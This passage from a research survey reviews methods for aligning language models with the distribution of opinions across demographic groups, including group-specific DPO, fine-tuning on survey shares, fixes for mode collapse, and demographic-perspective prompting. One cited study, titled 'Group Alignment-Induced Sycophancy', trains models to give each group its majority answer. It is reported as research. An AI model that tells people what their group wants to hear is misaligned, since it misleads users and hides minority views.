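One response to disagreement is to train a separate model for each group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, did this for 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They followed Yao and colleagues' approach to turn OpinionQA questions into conversations. In each preference pair, the chosen reply expressed the group's most common answer and the rejected reply expressed another. They tested the models on 265 questions held out of training.

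After DPO, every group's model picked that group's most common answer more often. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on all five dimensions, even though the groups compared on each dimension had equal amounts of training data. The widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. The Democrats' model started ahead of the Republicans' and improved more. The women's model started behind the men's, improved about three times as much and finished ahead.

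The models did learn something specific to their groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the DPO models chose their own group's answer 40.6% of the time, up from 29.1% before training, and another group's answer 28.0% of the time. SFT raised the share of own-group answers to 37.7%, and naming the group in the prompt raised it only to 30.2%. DPO improved the match more than SFT did in 83% of comparisons.

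These gains do not show how well the model represents minority views within a group. If 51% of Democrats choose an answer, every Democratic pair for that question labels it as chosen, and the model gets full marks for always giving it. Both the training and the score are therefore biased towards the majority view. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit and make no claim about the spread of opinion within a group. They also trained each model only once, so some of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

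### Fine-tuning on survey shares

A more direct approach is to train on the shares of people who chose each option. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did this with the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, using 70% of the OpinionQA questions for training and keeping 15% for the final test. Fine-tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the survey's from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions. The model had therefore done more than memorise the survey results, although test questions closely related to the training questions could have made the test easier.

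Jo also tried changing only the temperature. Using one temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question, which requires knowing the answers, reduced it to 0.11. So about half the original error came from how spread out the probabilities were, not from the order in which the model ranked the options.

Transfer to new topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics. Open-ended answers were much harder to match. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, fine-tuning lowered the total variation distance on new questions only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and the model lost some creative ability.

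Fine-tuning can also correct a model whose answers are too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by how often two independent answers agree. Ideally, the ratio of the model's agreement rate to the human rate is 1. Two random respondents to the EU question would agree 38% of the time. A model that always gave the majority answer would agree with itself every time, giving a ratio of 2.6, while a model that spread its answers evenly would have a ratio of 0.52.

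The experiments used four tuned models, including two from the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.2 on the General Social Survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey.

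The clearest cases of excessive variety were in programming, where both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than people did. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought their variety closer to the human level, as it did for two Gemma models that had been too uniform. These results are evidence against the idea that tuning always makes a model less varied, but they are weak evidence that models are too varied in their opinions.

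A model can have the right amount of variety, and so a ratio of 1, without matching the population. For example, if 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, a model that reverses the shares still has a ratio of exactly 1. The paper proves that the difference between the human and model agreement rates cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's, so a model that closely matches the population must have roughly the right amount of variety.

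### Prompting with many perspectives

Survey shares are often unavailable for a new question. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu and colleagues try to estimate them without training on opinion data. Their system always uses age and gender, and adds education, religion or ethnicity if a language model classifies them as relevant to the question. It forms groups from public population statistics, writes several perspectives for each group, and obtains a distribution of answers from each perspective. It then averages these distributions within each group and across groups.

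The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance on GlobalOpinionQA. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, combines models trained on texts from different communities.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Prompt asking for several viewpoints first | 0.391 | 0.481 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
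| Demographic Pluralism | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

The method did best with each of the four models. It worked best when every group had equal weight, though this was only slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population. This is surprising for a method based on demographic structure, but Wu and colleagues found that the predictions were less accurate for groups with larger weights, which helps to explain it. The result also fits the earlier suspicion that averaging alone provides part of the benefit.

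On a separate split with new questions, Wu and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on survey shares, as developed by Cao and colleagues. Fine-tuning was clearly better with Mistral, where its distance was 0.217 against 0.292 for Wu's method, but worse with the other three models. With Qwen2.5-7B, its distance was 0.539, worse than the 0.394 from simply naming the country. Jo's success with one small model therefore does not mean that training on survey shares will work equally well with every model.

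Shankar and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against surveys from Asia. The models matched public opinion reasonably well on broad social issues but poorly on religion, especially for minority groups. Prompts that described the respondent's background or used a local language reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.
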